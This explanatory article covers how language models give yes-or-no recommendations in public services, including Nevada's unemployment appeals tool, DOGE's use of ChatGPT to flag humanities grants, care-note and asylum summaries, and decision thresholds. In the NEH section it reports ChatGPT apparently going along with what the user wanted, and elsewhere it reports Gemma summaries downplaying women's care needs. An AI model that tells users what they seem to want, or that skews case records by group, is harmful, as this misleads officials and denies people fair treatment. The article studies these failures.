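# Yes-or-no recommendations by language models in public services, and how they can treat groups unequally

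## What a yes-or-no recommendation is and where public bodies use one

A yes-or-no recommendation is a language model's advice to choose one of two outcomes for a person, such as approving or denying a benefit, interviewing or rejecting a job applicant, or keeping or cancelling a grant. Public bodies and employers have begun to ask for such advice because casework requires a lot of reading, and language models process long documents quickly. The advice normally goes to an official (the caseworker, adjudicator or recruiter), who then decides. It may go against some groups more often than others, and a busy official may accept it without noticing.

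A language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers first train it on a very large amount of writing and then train it further to follow instructions. The text given to the model is called the prompt. In casework, the prompt consists of the question, with any instructions and rules, and the case file. The deployer, meaning the public body or employer that uses the model rather than the company that built it, writes the question, instructions and rules. The case file is everything the model receives about the person, whether forms, notes, transcripts or only a summary of them.

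A rule such as "deny if the worker quit without good cause" may be in the prompt, or the model may have learned something like it in training, but no programmer writes it into the model as code. Either way, the model produces both the word "deny" and the paragraph of reasons next to it by prediction, so the reasons can read well and still be wrong about the law or the file. Invented content of this sort is usually called hallucination.

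### Neighbouring kinds of tool

A fully automated decision takes effect without any official looking at it. In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a rule-based computer system that did not use a language model. It accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, often with no human review, and the state later found that most of the fully automated findings were wrong. A recommendation goes to an official before it affects anyone, but this protects people only to the extent that the official actually examines the case.

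Other tools do not recommend an outcome. A summary tool condenses the case file, while a policy-search chatbot finds the rule relevant to a question. The British Home Office has tried both on asylum claims. Chatbots for the public are more common. Nebraska is extending one across the state after a pilot at its motor vehicle department. During the pilot, it generated more than 3,400 referrals to online services and helped cut calls by 20% in some areas, according to StateScoop's *After successful DMV pilot, Nebraska expands Tyler Technologies AI tools statewide* (2026). A wrong answer from such a chatbot can waste someone's time, but the chatbot makes no recommendation about that person's entitlement.

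Dalberg's consultancy paper *Smarter systems, higher stakes* (2026) calls the first sort of help "navigation" and the second "decision support", and notes that a single benefits chatbot may do both. The two are hard to separate in practice. A caseworker who types "so does she qualify?" into a summary tool is asking for a recommendation, even if the agency bought the tool to write summaries.

Risk scores come from an older kind of statistical software. Analysts choose a fixed list of facts about each past case (age, previous reports, months out of work) and fit a formula that turns those facts into a number, such as the chance of long-term unemployment. An auditor can at least list the inputs. A language model takes free text, so anything in the case file may change the answer, including a name, a turn of phrase or the tone of the caseworker's notes.

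### Nevada's unemployment appeals tool

The clearest public example is a plan by Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR), which runs the state's unemployment benefits. Gizmodo's 2024 article *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* described the plan as the first of its kind in the United States.

When someone appeals an unemployment benefits decision in Nevada, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing over Zoom, takes evidence and testimony, and issues a written ruling within 30 days. After the hearing, the transcript and the documents in evidence go to a Google-run system that uses retrieval-augmented generation: software searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals, and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. The system then produces a draft ruling and an analysis of whether to approve, deny or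 modify the claim. Although "modify" is a third option, the question for most claimants is still whether they will be paid. Gizmodo reported that the referee signs and issues the ruling if they agree with it. Otherwise they revise it, and the state's employment department (DETR) investigates the discrepancy.

DETR's estimates of how much time this saves have changed. In mid-2024 its technology chief, Carl Stanfield, said an average ruling took three hours without the tool, while the tool produced a draft in five minutes, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*, published in May 2025, he estimated two minutes for the draft and another three to five for the referee's check. By March 2026 an agency spokesperson was saying the check could add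 10 to 30 minutes, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*.

Using the later figure, drafting and checking together take 15 to 35 minutes, which saves a lot of time on a ruling that would otherwise take three hours. But The Nevada Independent also reported that the simplest rulings take 10 minutes without AI. The new process would be slower for those, unless the referee does other work while the AI prepares the draft. The overall time saved therefore depends on the mix of easy and hard appeals, which DETR does not appear to have published.

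The project's total price is $2.6 million, of which the state had spent about $1.1 million by March 2026. The contract with Google, approved in August 2024, required state workers to judge 90% of the tool's decisions correct, and DETR wanted a somewhat higher rate. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents. Christopher Sewell, DETR's director, told The Nevada Independent that the agency had fixed both faults, but that teaching the system to make accurate rulings "is taking a lot longer than we thought."

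A 90 percent accuracy requirement is not high for a system of this kind. If the tool only just met it, 1,000 of every 10,000 drafts would be wrong, and the referees would have to catch them. Most of the critics focus on that review. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the savings appear only "if the review is very cursory". State senator Skip Daly made a similar point, that people get used to the tool and then comfortable with it. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, read the contract and security documents and thought the platform was secure, but still worried about bias, hallucination and reviewers who trust the output too much. The state workers' union, AFSCME Local 4041, objected that AI should never replace the judgment of public employees and that biased data can produce biased results.

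DETR responds that no ruling goes out without human review and that two state workers take part in the process. Stanfield made a better argument in Route Fifty, that the referees sat through the hearing and so know what to look for in the draft. An official who first learns of a case from a machine's summary lacks that knowledge. But the argument is less reassuring when a hearing lasted five hours with several witnesses, because a check of three to five minutes leaves no time to go back to the transcript.

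Mistakes that get past the referee may also be hard to undo. Elizabeth Carmona, another lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact. If the referee signs a draft containing an invented fact, the court may have to accept that fact.

State senator Dina Neal objected instead that claimants' appeals go through the system without their consent and that Google gains some control over state data. DETR has a fairly full reply to the concern about data. Google will not have access to personally identifiable information from the hearings, the data stays in the continental United States, and the state controls the encryption keys. A governance committee is also due to meet quarterly once the tool is live to check for hallucinations and bias. DETR has little reply on consent, and Neal plans to reintroduce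 an AI oversight bill in 2027.

It is hard to establish what has happened since March 2026. The news report from that month said the tool would come into use "in the coming weeks". That spring, the human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll wrote in *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, that DETR "has rolled out" the tool, but he didn't say how many appeals had been decided with it. DETR has apparently published nothing since on how many rulings began as machine drafts, how often referees overrode them, or whether outcomes differed between groups of claimants.

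The same caution applies to the agency's earlier claims. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for a government technology award, reports that decision times were "reduced by up to 75%" and that case consistency and equity "significantly improved". It doesn't give the number of cases or explain how equity was measured. Route Fifty also described the tool as already in use in May 2025, ten months before the reported rollout. The figures probably come from tests or a limited trial.

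Referees cleared most of the backlog by hand, without the tool. Sewell told Gizmodo that DETR had more than 40,000 pending appeals in 2023 and fewer than 5,000 by about September 2024, a month after the state approved the contract.

### Uses elsewhere

Nevada looks unusual. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, finds in its survey *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence in Social Security* that agencies mainly use AI to answer clients' questions, automate back-office work and detect fraud. Austria, Canada, Finland and the United States, for example, have used it to sort documents and direct mail and calls. Few cases were mature and well documented, which limited what the survey could examine.

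One of them comes very close to making an eligibility decision. In Catalonia, energy companies must keep supplying certain households that cannot pay, and a shared public system gathers data on each household, checks whether it qualifies and fills in the report. The system follows fixed rules and always gives the same output for the same input. Like Michigan's system, it is not a language model, and it shows that an agency with clear criteria and good data may not need one.

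About half of the public employment services in OECD countries use AI, most often to match jobseekers with vacancies. That figure covers AI of every kind, so it gives little indication of how many services ask a language model yes-or-no questions. Some services also use an older kind of tool, which scores people's risk of long-term unemployment. The OECD warns that such tools can reproduce existing inequalities through proxies such as location or education. Outside benefits and employment, staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency used ChatGPT in 2025 when choosing programs to cut, including humanities projects, according to David Colborne's opinion column *You're mad at policy, not AI* in The Nevada Independent.

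*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on real child welfare files from a large Canadian agency, which suspected it was keeping some families under supervision for too long. Most families have a service plan with activities to complete, such as a parent learning to control anger, and caseworkers write notes on every contact. The researchers took 100 cases, 25 from each of four bands of duration, and ran Llama 3.1, a small open model, on the notes without sending them to an outside company. They prompted the model to summarise a note, assess whether the summary indicated progress on a given activity, and answer strictly yes or no. One researcher read and labelled all 6,031 notes by hand, checking doubtful ones with colleagues at the agency.

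| Length of case | Agreement with human label | Cohen's kappa | False yes | False no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80.4% | 0.60 | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146–232 days | 78.2% | 0.55 | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233–387 days | 72.7% | 0.40 | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388–840 days | 73.0% | 0.47 | 38.2% | 13.4% |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. "False yes" is the share of notes without relevant progress that the model marked yes, and "false no" is the share of notes with relevant progress that it marked no. The errors leaned heavily toward false yes. In the third band, the model marked yes on nearly half of the notes in which the human reader had found no relevant progress.

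Moon and colleagues traced many errors to particular causes. A phrase like "safety plan" has a precise meaning in social work, but the model answered yes to almost anything about safety. Anonymisation had removed the names, so the model could mistake a note about one parent for progress by the other. It also wrongly answered no when it did not recognise that a hospital's acronym and the words "Form 1" referred to mental health treatment.

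A stronger model would probably fix much of this, since Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and the version used here was small enough to run on an ordinary computer. It would not help with the notes that the humans were unsure about. One plan called for the agency to engage separated parents with a family mediator, but the caseworker ended up reluctantly doing the mediation without one. Whether that counted as progress depended on whether one took the view of management or of front-line staff.

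The study tested notes. It did not recommend what to do with a family or compare groups, but a count of such answers could easily be used in a decision to close a case. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026), a paper by other researchers on how algorithms allocate scarce services, uses the same method to establish whether child welfare notes documented progress.

### Why agencies want these tools

Delay is the reason agencies give most often, and it is a serious one. At the height of the pandemic, Nevada received 200,000 unemployment claims a week instead of the usual 20,000, and people waiting on an appeal may be unable to pay rent. Hiring does not solve this quickly, because referees need to know a great deal of law. Colborne's column reports that New Jersey's labor commissioner once brought a legislative hearing a box of federal unemployment regulations that ran to 7,119 pages, and Nevada adds more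 than 100 pages of its own. Colborne concludes that software laid over such rules will only deliver the same failures sooner. That seems too strong, because even under bad rules, a correct answer in a week is worth more to a claimant than the same answer in four months.

Agencies also hope to make fewer mistakes and treat people more evenly. Two referees may rule differently on the same facts, and Nevada DETR presents consistency as a way to make decisions fairer. Municipalities in Catalonia applied the energy law differently until they shared one system. But a harsh tendency in a shared model affects every case that passes through it, while a harsh referee affects only one caseload. Another OECD paper, *Using AI to manage minimum income benefits and unemployment assistance*, says AI could bring quicker payment and better take-up among people who are entitled, or could systematically bias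 eligibility assessments.

Amy Perez, who worked on unemployment modernisation in Colorado and at the US Department of Labor, suggested to Gizmodo that an agency should use such a tool only once it has established that the tool is at least as good as a human. To apply this sensible standard, an agency has to know how often its own officials err, and in which direction.

### Who bears the errors

The direction of a mistake matters because wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals harm different people. A claimant refused a benefit they are entitled to bears the harm at once, in missed rent or an unpaid bill, and must find the time and knowledge to challenge the decision. A wrongful approval costs the fund and those who pay into it, though the claimant may later be told to repay the money. In hiring, a wrongly rejected applicant loses a chance at the job and the employer never learns of the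 mistake, while a wrongful approval wastes an hour of interviewing. In child welfare, both mistakes are serious. A false finding of progress may leave a child in danger, and a false finding of no progress keeps a family under supervision it no longer needs.

A single success rate doesn't show all this. Suppose 1,000 people appeal, 500 of them are entitled to benefits, and two tools each make 100 errors. The first tool's errors are all wrongful approvals. The second's are all wrongful refusals, so it refuses a fifth of the people who should be paid. Both tools meet a 90% target. Now suppose that 100 of the 500 entitled people testified through an interpreter, and that 60 of the 100 wrongful refusals went to them. The second tool then wrongly refuses 60% of this group and 10% of the other 400 entitled people, but its overall success rate is still 90%.

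That gap is a group difference, meaning a systematic gap between groups in how often the model recommends the favourable outcome or how often it errs. The law distinguishes two ways it can arise. In the first, the model's answer changes because of the group itself. For example, some answers flip when the name or stated race in a case file is changed and everything else stays the same. Race, sex, age and disability are protected characteristics, which are traits on which the law forbids or limits unequal treatment. American lawyers call unequal treatment based on such a trait disparate treatment, and British and European lawyers call it direct discrimination.

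In the second, the deployer applies one practice to everybody and the results are unequal. For example, a deployer might instruct the model to recommend denial whenever the transcript contains no clear answer to a key question. The instruction mentions no group, but if transcription software garbles the speech of people with strong accents or speech impairments, their files will contain fewer clear answers and they will receive more denials. This is called disparate impact in the United States and indirect discrimination in Europe. Whether such a practice is unlawful depends on how well the deployer can justify it, and sometimes a gap reflects real differences in the cases. Swapping the names in the file would not reveal the transcription problem, because the errors were in the transcript before the model received it.

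## The question the model is asked and the record it is given

A garbled transcript can skew a recommendation, and so can other faults in the question or record given to the model. The wording of the question determines what counts as a yes, and the record is often a short description or summary rather than the full documents. Faults in either affect the answer even if the model reads every word of the prompt correctly.

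A court case over American humanities grants provides the best-documented example of a model being asked a bad question. The evidence about the record a model is given comes from Britain, where social workers and asylum caseworkers use language models to summarise notes and interviews.

### Choosing humanities grants to cancel

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that pays for books, archives, exhibitions and teaching. Expert panels, agency staff and a council of mostly private citizens normally review an application before the chair decides. The agency almost never takes a grant back. Adam Wolfson, a senior official there, could think of only "a couple" of terminations in about two decades, and the examples he recalled involved grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

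In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end, as far as the law allowed, grants associated with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) went through the awards made since January 2021 and rated each one's connection with these subjects high, medium or low, or "N/A" if they saw none. On 12 March the agency's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body Trump had set up. Both were in their twenties. Judge Colleen McMahon found in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that neither had worked in government before or had any experience reviewing humanities projects.

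Fox had already made a first selection by searching grant descriptions for terms such as "tribal", "immigrants", "gay", "equality", "citizenship" and "melting pot", which he called "Detection Codes". He sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The list had no corresponding terms for majority groups, such as "white" or "heterosexual", according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), a court filing by one of the organisations that later sued. The keyword list was crude, but anyone who has it can work out why it caught a particular grant.

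For each of the 1,162 grants that NEH staff had rated N/A, Fox then gave ChatGPT the grant's description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a factual reply of fewer than 120 characters that began with yes or no and then gave a brief explanation. The full prompt, which ACLS (the American Council of Learned Societies) reproduces in its list of exhibits, also instructed ChatGPT not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". At least two of the answers quoted in the ruling use them anyway, so either ChatGPT didn't follow that instruction or Fox changed the prompt at some point.

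### What was wrong with the question

Fox did not define DEI in the prompt, and he admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. The term can mean a hiring preference, a training course, or any scholarship that deals with a minority. Fox himself used it very broadly, to cover any grant about a particular ethnicity, culture, gender or religion. Nothing in the procedure ensured that ChatGPT applied the same meaning to all 1,162 descriptions.

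The words "at all" made matters worse, because they set the bar at any connection whatsoever. Most work in the humanities is about people and their cultures, so a determined reader can connect almost all of it with diversity. Suppose Fox had asked instead whether the main purpose of a project was to change who gets hired or admitted somewhere. A history of a massacre would then get a no, from the same model and the same description. (Much smaller changes, such as the order of the options, can also alter an answer, as the next section explains.)

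The prompt required ChatGPT to begin its answer with yes or no, and didn't offer it the option to abstain by answering that the information was insufficient. It also didn't ask about a project's purpose, methods or scholarly value.

ChatGPT would often have had good reason to abstain, because it had so little to read. Fox and Cavanaugh worked from the short descriptions in a spreadsheet and did not open the applications, NEH staff's review materials, or the projects' websites. When asked whether they had looked at applications or other outside sources, Cavanaugh answered "We did not", though he considered the descriptions thorough.

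Short descriptions are also a biased sample of what a project involves. The law that governs NEH directs it to give "particular regard" to scholars and institutions that "have traditionally been underrepresented". Applicants therefore had a good reason to mention inclusion or overlooked voices in a summary, even when the work consisted of photographing old manuscripts. This wording probably helped projects win grants, but it could now contribute to the grants being terminated.

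### What ChatGPT flagged

Many of the flagged projects did concern a minority, and the explanation often did little more than name the group. ChatGPT answered yes to a documentary about the Colfax Massacre of Black Americans during Reconstruction, explaining that the event "significantly impacted Black civil rights". It also answered yes to an anthology of Holocaust stories by Soviet Jewish writers, and to a book on deaths in the boarding schools to which the US government sent Native American children.

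Other answers are harder to connect with any usual meaning of the term.

| Project | Reason ChatGPT gave for answering yes |
|---|---|
| A museum pavilion for a full-size whale skeleton | It would create an "inclusive and impactful experience" |
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | It would celebrate Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| An edition of the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome | It "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |
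| Digitising Boston Pops concert broadcasts from 1958 to 1979 | It would share "valuable cultural heritage" |
| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | The industry had influenced municipal officials |
| A medical humanities course at Georgetown University | It would enhance the well-being of students |

The whaling museum's description contained the word "inclusive", but most of the others in the table have no such obvious trigger. McMahon suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that the user was looking for reasons to say yes, and supplied them. This guess is plausible, since language models tend to go along with what a user seems to want, but the phrase "relate at all" might be enough to explain many of these answers. Running the same descriptions again with a neutral question would help to separate the two explanations, but the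 ruling does not mention such a test.

ChatGPT did sometimes answer no. It answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, on the ground that recognising their contributions was in line with DEI. It answered no for a programme in which veterans, serving soldiers and residents of West Texas would read war literature, because the programme "focuses on veterans". This comparison is close to a matched test, in which a model receives two files that are identical except for a sign of group membership. It suggests that the veterans' ethnicity made the difference but cannot prove it, because the projects' activities also differed.

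The unequal treatment came mostly from the question ChatGPT was asked. If ethnicity did make the difference, ChatGPT was arguably answering correctly, because Fox wanted to find projects about minorities and a project about Chinese Americans is one. A more capable model would have rejected the Roman laws and the whale skeleton, but it might have picked out the minority subjects even more reliably.

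The groups in this case are the subjects of the projects, not the applicants. A white historian writing about the Colfax Massacre would have faced the same question as a Black one. The court did not compare how often Black and white grantees, or men and women, lost their funding, so the case provides no selection rate for any group of people. But a similar question could easily produce a gap between groups of claimants. Suppose a benefits agency asked a model, "Is there anything unusual about this household?" Families with three generations under one roof, which are more common in some ethnic groups than in others, would probably get a yes more often.

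### From the answers to the termination list

Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale". He combined them with the ratings from NEH staff, counting a grant as a yes if the staff had flagged it at any level. This produced a list of 1,057 grants marked as DEI.

That figure includes the staff's own flags, so it is not the number of times ChatGPT answered yes. The American Council of Learned Societies also reports that about 400 grants had no flag from either the staff or ChatGPT. If all of those were among the 1,162 grants in which NEH staff had seen no connection with DEI, ChatGPT answered yes for the other 760 or so, about two in three.

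A "no" from the model did little to protect a grant from cancellation. Fox and Cavanaugh presumed that the roughly 400 unflagged grants from the Biden years were wasteful, and marked them for termination unless they matched the new administration's priorities. Only about 40 grants survived, many of them archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. DOGE cancelled more than 1,400, worth over $100 million.

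A yes from ChatGPT still mattered, because Cavanaugh agreed in testimony that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep. A grant that got a no had perhaps a one in ten chance of being kept. ChatGPT's answers probably changed the outcome for fewer grants than the size of the list suggests, but they supplied a written reason for hundreds of cancellations.

NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know where those reasons came from. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that where the rationale made clear that a project had no DEI component, "there is no justification for canceling the project's funding". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the recommendation. DOGE then sent the termination notices with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. Neither DEI nor ChatGPT appears in the text of the notice quoted in the ruling.

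The public learned of the prompt only through the lawsuit. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned the keyword lists or ChatGPT. After the judge ordered a fuller search, it produced about 3,700 more. Without them, a grantee could have contested the cancellation but not the question behind it. (A later section deals with the duty to tell people when a model has played a part.)

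### The ruling of May 2026

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled against the government without a trial, because the important facts were not in dispute. There were three grounds:

- DOGE had no legal authority over NEH grants. Congress had given that authority to the agency's chair.
- Cancelling grants because of the viewpoint they seemed to express, or because the Biden administration had awarded them, violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech.
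- Using race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation to pick out grants violated the guarantee of equal protection in the Fifth Amendment.

The government argued that it had lawfully carried out the president's directives and that its aims included rewarding merit and reducing waste, but DOGE had not assessed the merit of any project. McMahon accepted that a new administration may set lawful priorities for future grants. But Congress had told NEH to support work on minority and tribal cultures, and DOGE treated those subjects as a reason to cancel grants.

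Government lawyers also argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing, not the government's. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Fox described the answers as an "intermediary step", but the government could not identify any grant that he had decided not to terminate after reviewing ChatGPT's rationale and disagreeing with it. Fox also testified that he had done nothing to prevent ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI from discriminating by race. When lawyers asked him about the Colfax Massacre film, he agreed with ChatGPT's answer because the film was "focused on a singular race".

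Judge McMahon held that the accuracy of ChatGPT's label did not matter, because the label led to cancellation whether it was right or wrong. That reasoning is persuasive. A careful definition of DEI would probably have kept the label off the whale skeleton grant, though that grant might still have been cancelled as wasteful. But it would not have made it lawful to cancel a grant for a film because its subject was the killing of Black people.

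The injunction permanently bars the government from enforcing the cancellations, but NEH may still end a grant for lawful reasons specific to that grant. The Associated Press reported the next day that it was not yet clear whether the government would appeal (Collins (2026), in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*).

NEH had begun to restore the grants by 30 June, according to the Free Speech Center's encyclopedia entry *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, which mentions no appeal. A trial court issued the ruling, so other judges may follow its reasoning on AI but do not have to.

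### Care notes and the sex of the patient

A model can give a skewed answer to a sensible question if the record it is given is skewed. In casework, that record is increasingly a summary written by another model. More than half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, according to the London School of Economics' research announcement *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025). It is unclear which models they use.

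Sam Rickman, the lead researcher, started from the real case notes of 617 adults receiving social care. He had several models summarise two versions of each person's notes, identical except that one described a man and the other a woman. This produced 29,616 pairs of summaries, an average of 48 per person. Men and women who receive care may differ in age, illness and family support, so comparing summaries of actual men with those of actual women would mix those differences with any that the model introduced.

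In its summaries, Google's Gemma model described the same needs more mildly when the person was a woman. It used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men, and was more likely to leave out a woman's need or describe it in less serious terms. Meta's Llama 3, a model of the same generation, did not use different language for the two sexes. Gemma's differences were also larger than those of the 2019 Google and Meta models that Rickman used as benchmarks.

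A newer model is not necessarily fairer, and a council cannot assume that a result for one model holds for another. Gemma and Llama 3 both date from 2024, so the study is weak evidence about the models on sale now. "Significantly" here means that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With nearly 30,000 pairs, even a difference too small for a social worker to notice can be significant.

Rickman is concerned because people get social care according to how much they appear to need. Suppose a council pays for a daily visit when someone cannot wash without help. A model given identical notes about a man and a woman writes that he "is unable to wash himself" and that she "needs some support with washing". A social worker who reads only the summaries could reasonably approve the visit for him and refuse it for her, without treating men and women differently. A second model that recommended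 yes or no from the summaries could do the same.

As with a garbled transcript, testing that second model alone would not reveal the problem. An auditor has to make the swap in the original notes and follow both versions through to the recommendation. Even then, the test would miss any bias in how social workers wrote the notes, because both versions would contain it.

The LSE study found differences in the summaries but did not measure whether social workers reached different decisions after reading them, and Rickman described the risk to women's care as conditional. Social workers who have met the person or who go back to the notes may correct for a mild summary, but those who rely on the summary to save time are less likely to.

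### Summaries of asylum interviews

The British Home Office uses two language-model tools in asylum cases. One summarises claimants' interviews, and the other searches policy on the countries claimants have left. Neither recommends granting or refusing asylum, but both write new text, so they can omit or reframe a fact the decision depends on. Both use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The policy-search tool was available to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025, and the summary tool was available to all caseworkers from April 2026.

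These dates come from Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, so the report's conclusions need some caution. Its factual findings are better supported, by ministers' answers and letters and by responses to freedom of information requests.

The Home Office published an evaluation of its pilot in April 2025. According to Open Rights Group, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or had information missing, and the evaluators removed them from the pilot. Among caseworkers, 23% were not fully confident in the summaries and 5% were not confident in the accuracy of the policy search.

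The government argues that the tools make casework more efficient. If the decisions are as good, this benefits claimants, who cannot settle anywhere while they wait. Most caseworkers in the pilot apparently had full confidence in the summaries, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, because a caseworker who reads only the summary cannot notice what it leaves out.

In the pilot, somebody identified the faulty 9% of summaries and removed them. But Open Rights Group found that in live use, Home Office experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July 2026, and that the error rate in those checks was higher than in the pilot. The group also says that the summaries have no quality assurance, which presumably means that nobody checks them before caseworkers use them, since the experts did check a few afterwards.

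If the tool had produced 10,000 summaries, experts checking 0.3% of them would have read 30. Finding five bad ones would suggest an error rate of 17%, but a tool with the pilot's rate of 9% would produce five or more in 30 about one time in eight. The higher live rate may therefore be partly chance, depending on the real numbers. The bigger problem is that such a small sample also could not show with any confidence that the tool was safe.

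It would be even less useful for finding group differences. Open Rights Group reports error rates for all claimants together, with no breakdown by nationality, language, sex or type of claim. Errors might fall unevenly because many claimants speak through an interpreter, and some tell their story out of order or mention the most important event only briefly. A model might summarise a clear, chronological account better. This is only a hypothesis, and 30 checks divided among dozens of nationalities could not test it.

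Researchers outside the Home Office cannot easily test it either. The department has refused to release the prompts, which tell the model what to keep and what to drop from an interview. It has released its data protection assessments only with parts blacked out, and it has no plans for an independent audit. It does not tell claimants when a model has summarised their interview, so they have little chance to correct a mistake in the summary before a caseworker relies on it.

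As with the care notes, a faulty summary may not lead to a wrong decision. A caseworker may know the transcript well enough to spot the fault, or the missing detail may not matter. To find out how often faulty summaries change decisions, the Home Office could have some caseworkers decide a set of past claims from the full transcripts and others decide the same claims from the summaries, then compare the refusals for each group of claimants. The pilot and live figures that Open Rights Group reports cover errors in the summaries and caseworkers' confidence, but not the decisions that followed.

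## How a model's answer becomes a yes or a no

The model uses the question and the case file in the prompt to assign probabilities to "yes" and "no", which determine its one-word answer. In a close case, a small change in those probabilities can change the answer, and some changes come only from the form of the question, such as whether "yes" or "no" is listed first.

### From probabilities to one word

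A language model calculates a probability for every word that could come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Suppose an agency asks, "Should we approve this claim? Answer yes or no." The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and "no" a probability of 0.50. The remaining 0.20 belongs to words such as "based" or "the", which would begin a longer reply. To compare only the two permitted answers, software divides each probability by their sum, a step known as normalisation:

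p(yes) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50) = 0.375

The software can then take the most likely word, here "no", which amounts to a threshold of 50% for a yes. The deployer may choose a different threshold. At 30%, the same claim gets a yes. An agency might prefer a lower threshold if it thinks wrongful refusals do more harm than wrongful approvals. Chat programs often pick the word at random, weighted by the probabilities. This claim would then get a yes three times in eight, and could get different answers on different days.

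The way software reads a model's answer also affects how often that answer is right. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, gave an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-7B, a set of invented customer-service cases with written rules. When they compared the probabilities of the two permitted answers, the model was right 79% of the time. When they let it write a reply and read the answer from that, it was right 93% of the time. A test of a model is therefore a poor guide to a live system that reads the model's answers differently.

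### Why small shifts matter most near the threshold

Probabilities are an awkward measure of how strongly something pushes an answer. A push that lowers a 50% chance of yes to 45% lowers a 95% chance only to 94%. Statisticians avoid this by using log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of yes divided by the chance of no. They are 0 when the chance of yes is 50%, positive above that and negative below. A probability of 37.5% is −0.51 in log-odds, and 90% is 2.2. Both pushes in the last paragraph lower the log-odds by 0.2.

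In a hypothetical example, two groups of claimants have equally good cases. Each case has a score, the log-odds of yes, and the model recommends yes when the score is above 0. The first group's scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The way the second group's files are written lowers each of their scores by 0.2.

| First group's mean score | Yes, first group | Yes, second group | Extra refusals per 10,000 people in the second group |
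|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 42.1% | 793 |
| −1.5 | 6.7% | 4.5% | 222 |
| 3 | 99.87% | 99.74% | 12 |

The push is the same size in every row, but it changes more answers where more cases are close to the threshold. A test that used only clear-cut files would therefore find almost no unequal treatment, even if the same model refused hundreds of borderline claimants because of their group. How large the problem appears also depends on the measure. In the middle row, the gap is only 2.2 percentage points, but the second group gets a yes two-thirds as often as the first, which is a worse impact ratio than in the top row.

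Moving the threshold has the same effect as moving the scores. If the first group's mean score is 0 and the agency raises the threshold from 50% to 82%, which is 1.5 in log-odds, the share of yes answers falls from 50.0% to 6.7% in the first group and from 42.1% to 4.5% in the second. So a lean toward no that applies equally to everybody can still change the gap between groups.

### Typed decision models

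A typed decision model takes the case file and a question with a fixed set of answers, and returns only probabilities instead of a written reply. The company TypeSafe AI released the first widely used one, Jev, on 15 September 2026. Jev handles choices among named options, scores on a scale, and true-or-false statements.

OpenAI put a competing service on general release on 22 October (*Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026). When the programmer Simon Willison asked it whether a photo of two pelicans contained any mammals, it returned only a probability of 0.0 (*Release*, 2026). Rao notes that these models are fast because they don't generate text, which often contains the reasoning behind a conclusion (*Decision models like Jev don't explain their answers*, 2026).

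TypeSafe trains Jev for calibration, which means that answers with a probability of 80% should be right about 80% of the time. Because calibration is an average, a model can be calibrated over all claimants while its probabilities are too low for one group and too high for another.

According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), the recruitment service Jack & Jill uses the model Jev to score 6,000 candidates for each open role and passes the top 2,000 to a second model. This cutoff works as a threshold, so the candidate ranked 2,001st gets a no. Jev's shortlists kept 94.6% of the candidates whom hiring managers later asked to meet, compared with 93.9% for the Google model it replaced, at about an eighth of the cost. The difference between the two percentages was not statistically significant, and AI Engineer gives no figures for different groups of candidates.

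### A lean toward yes or toward no

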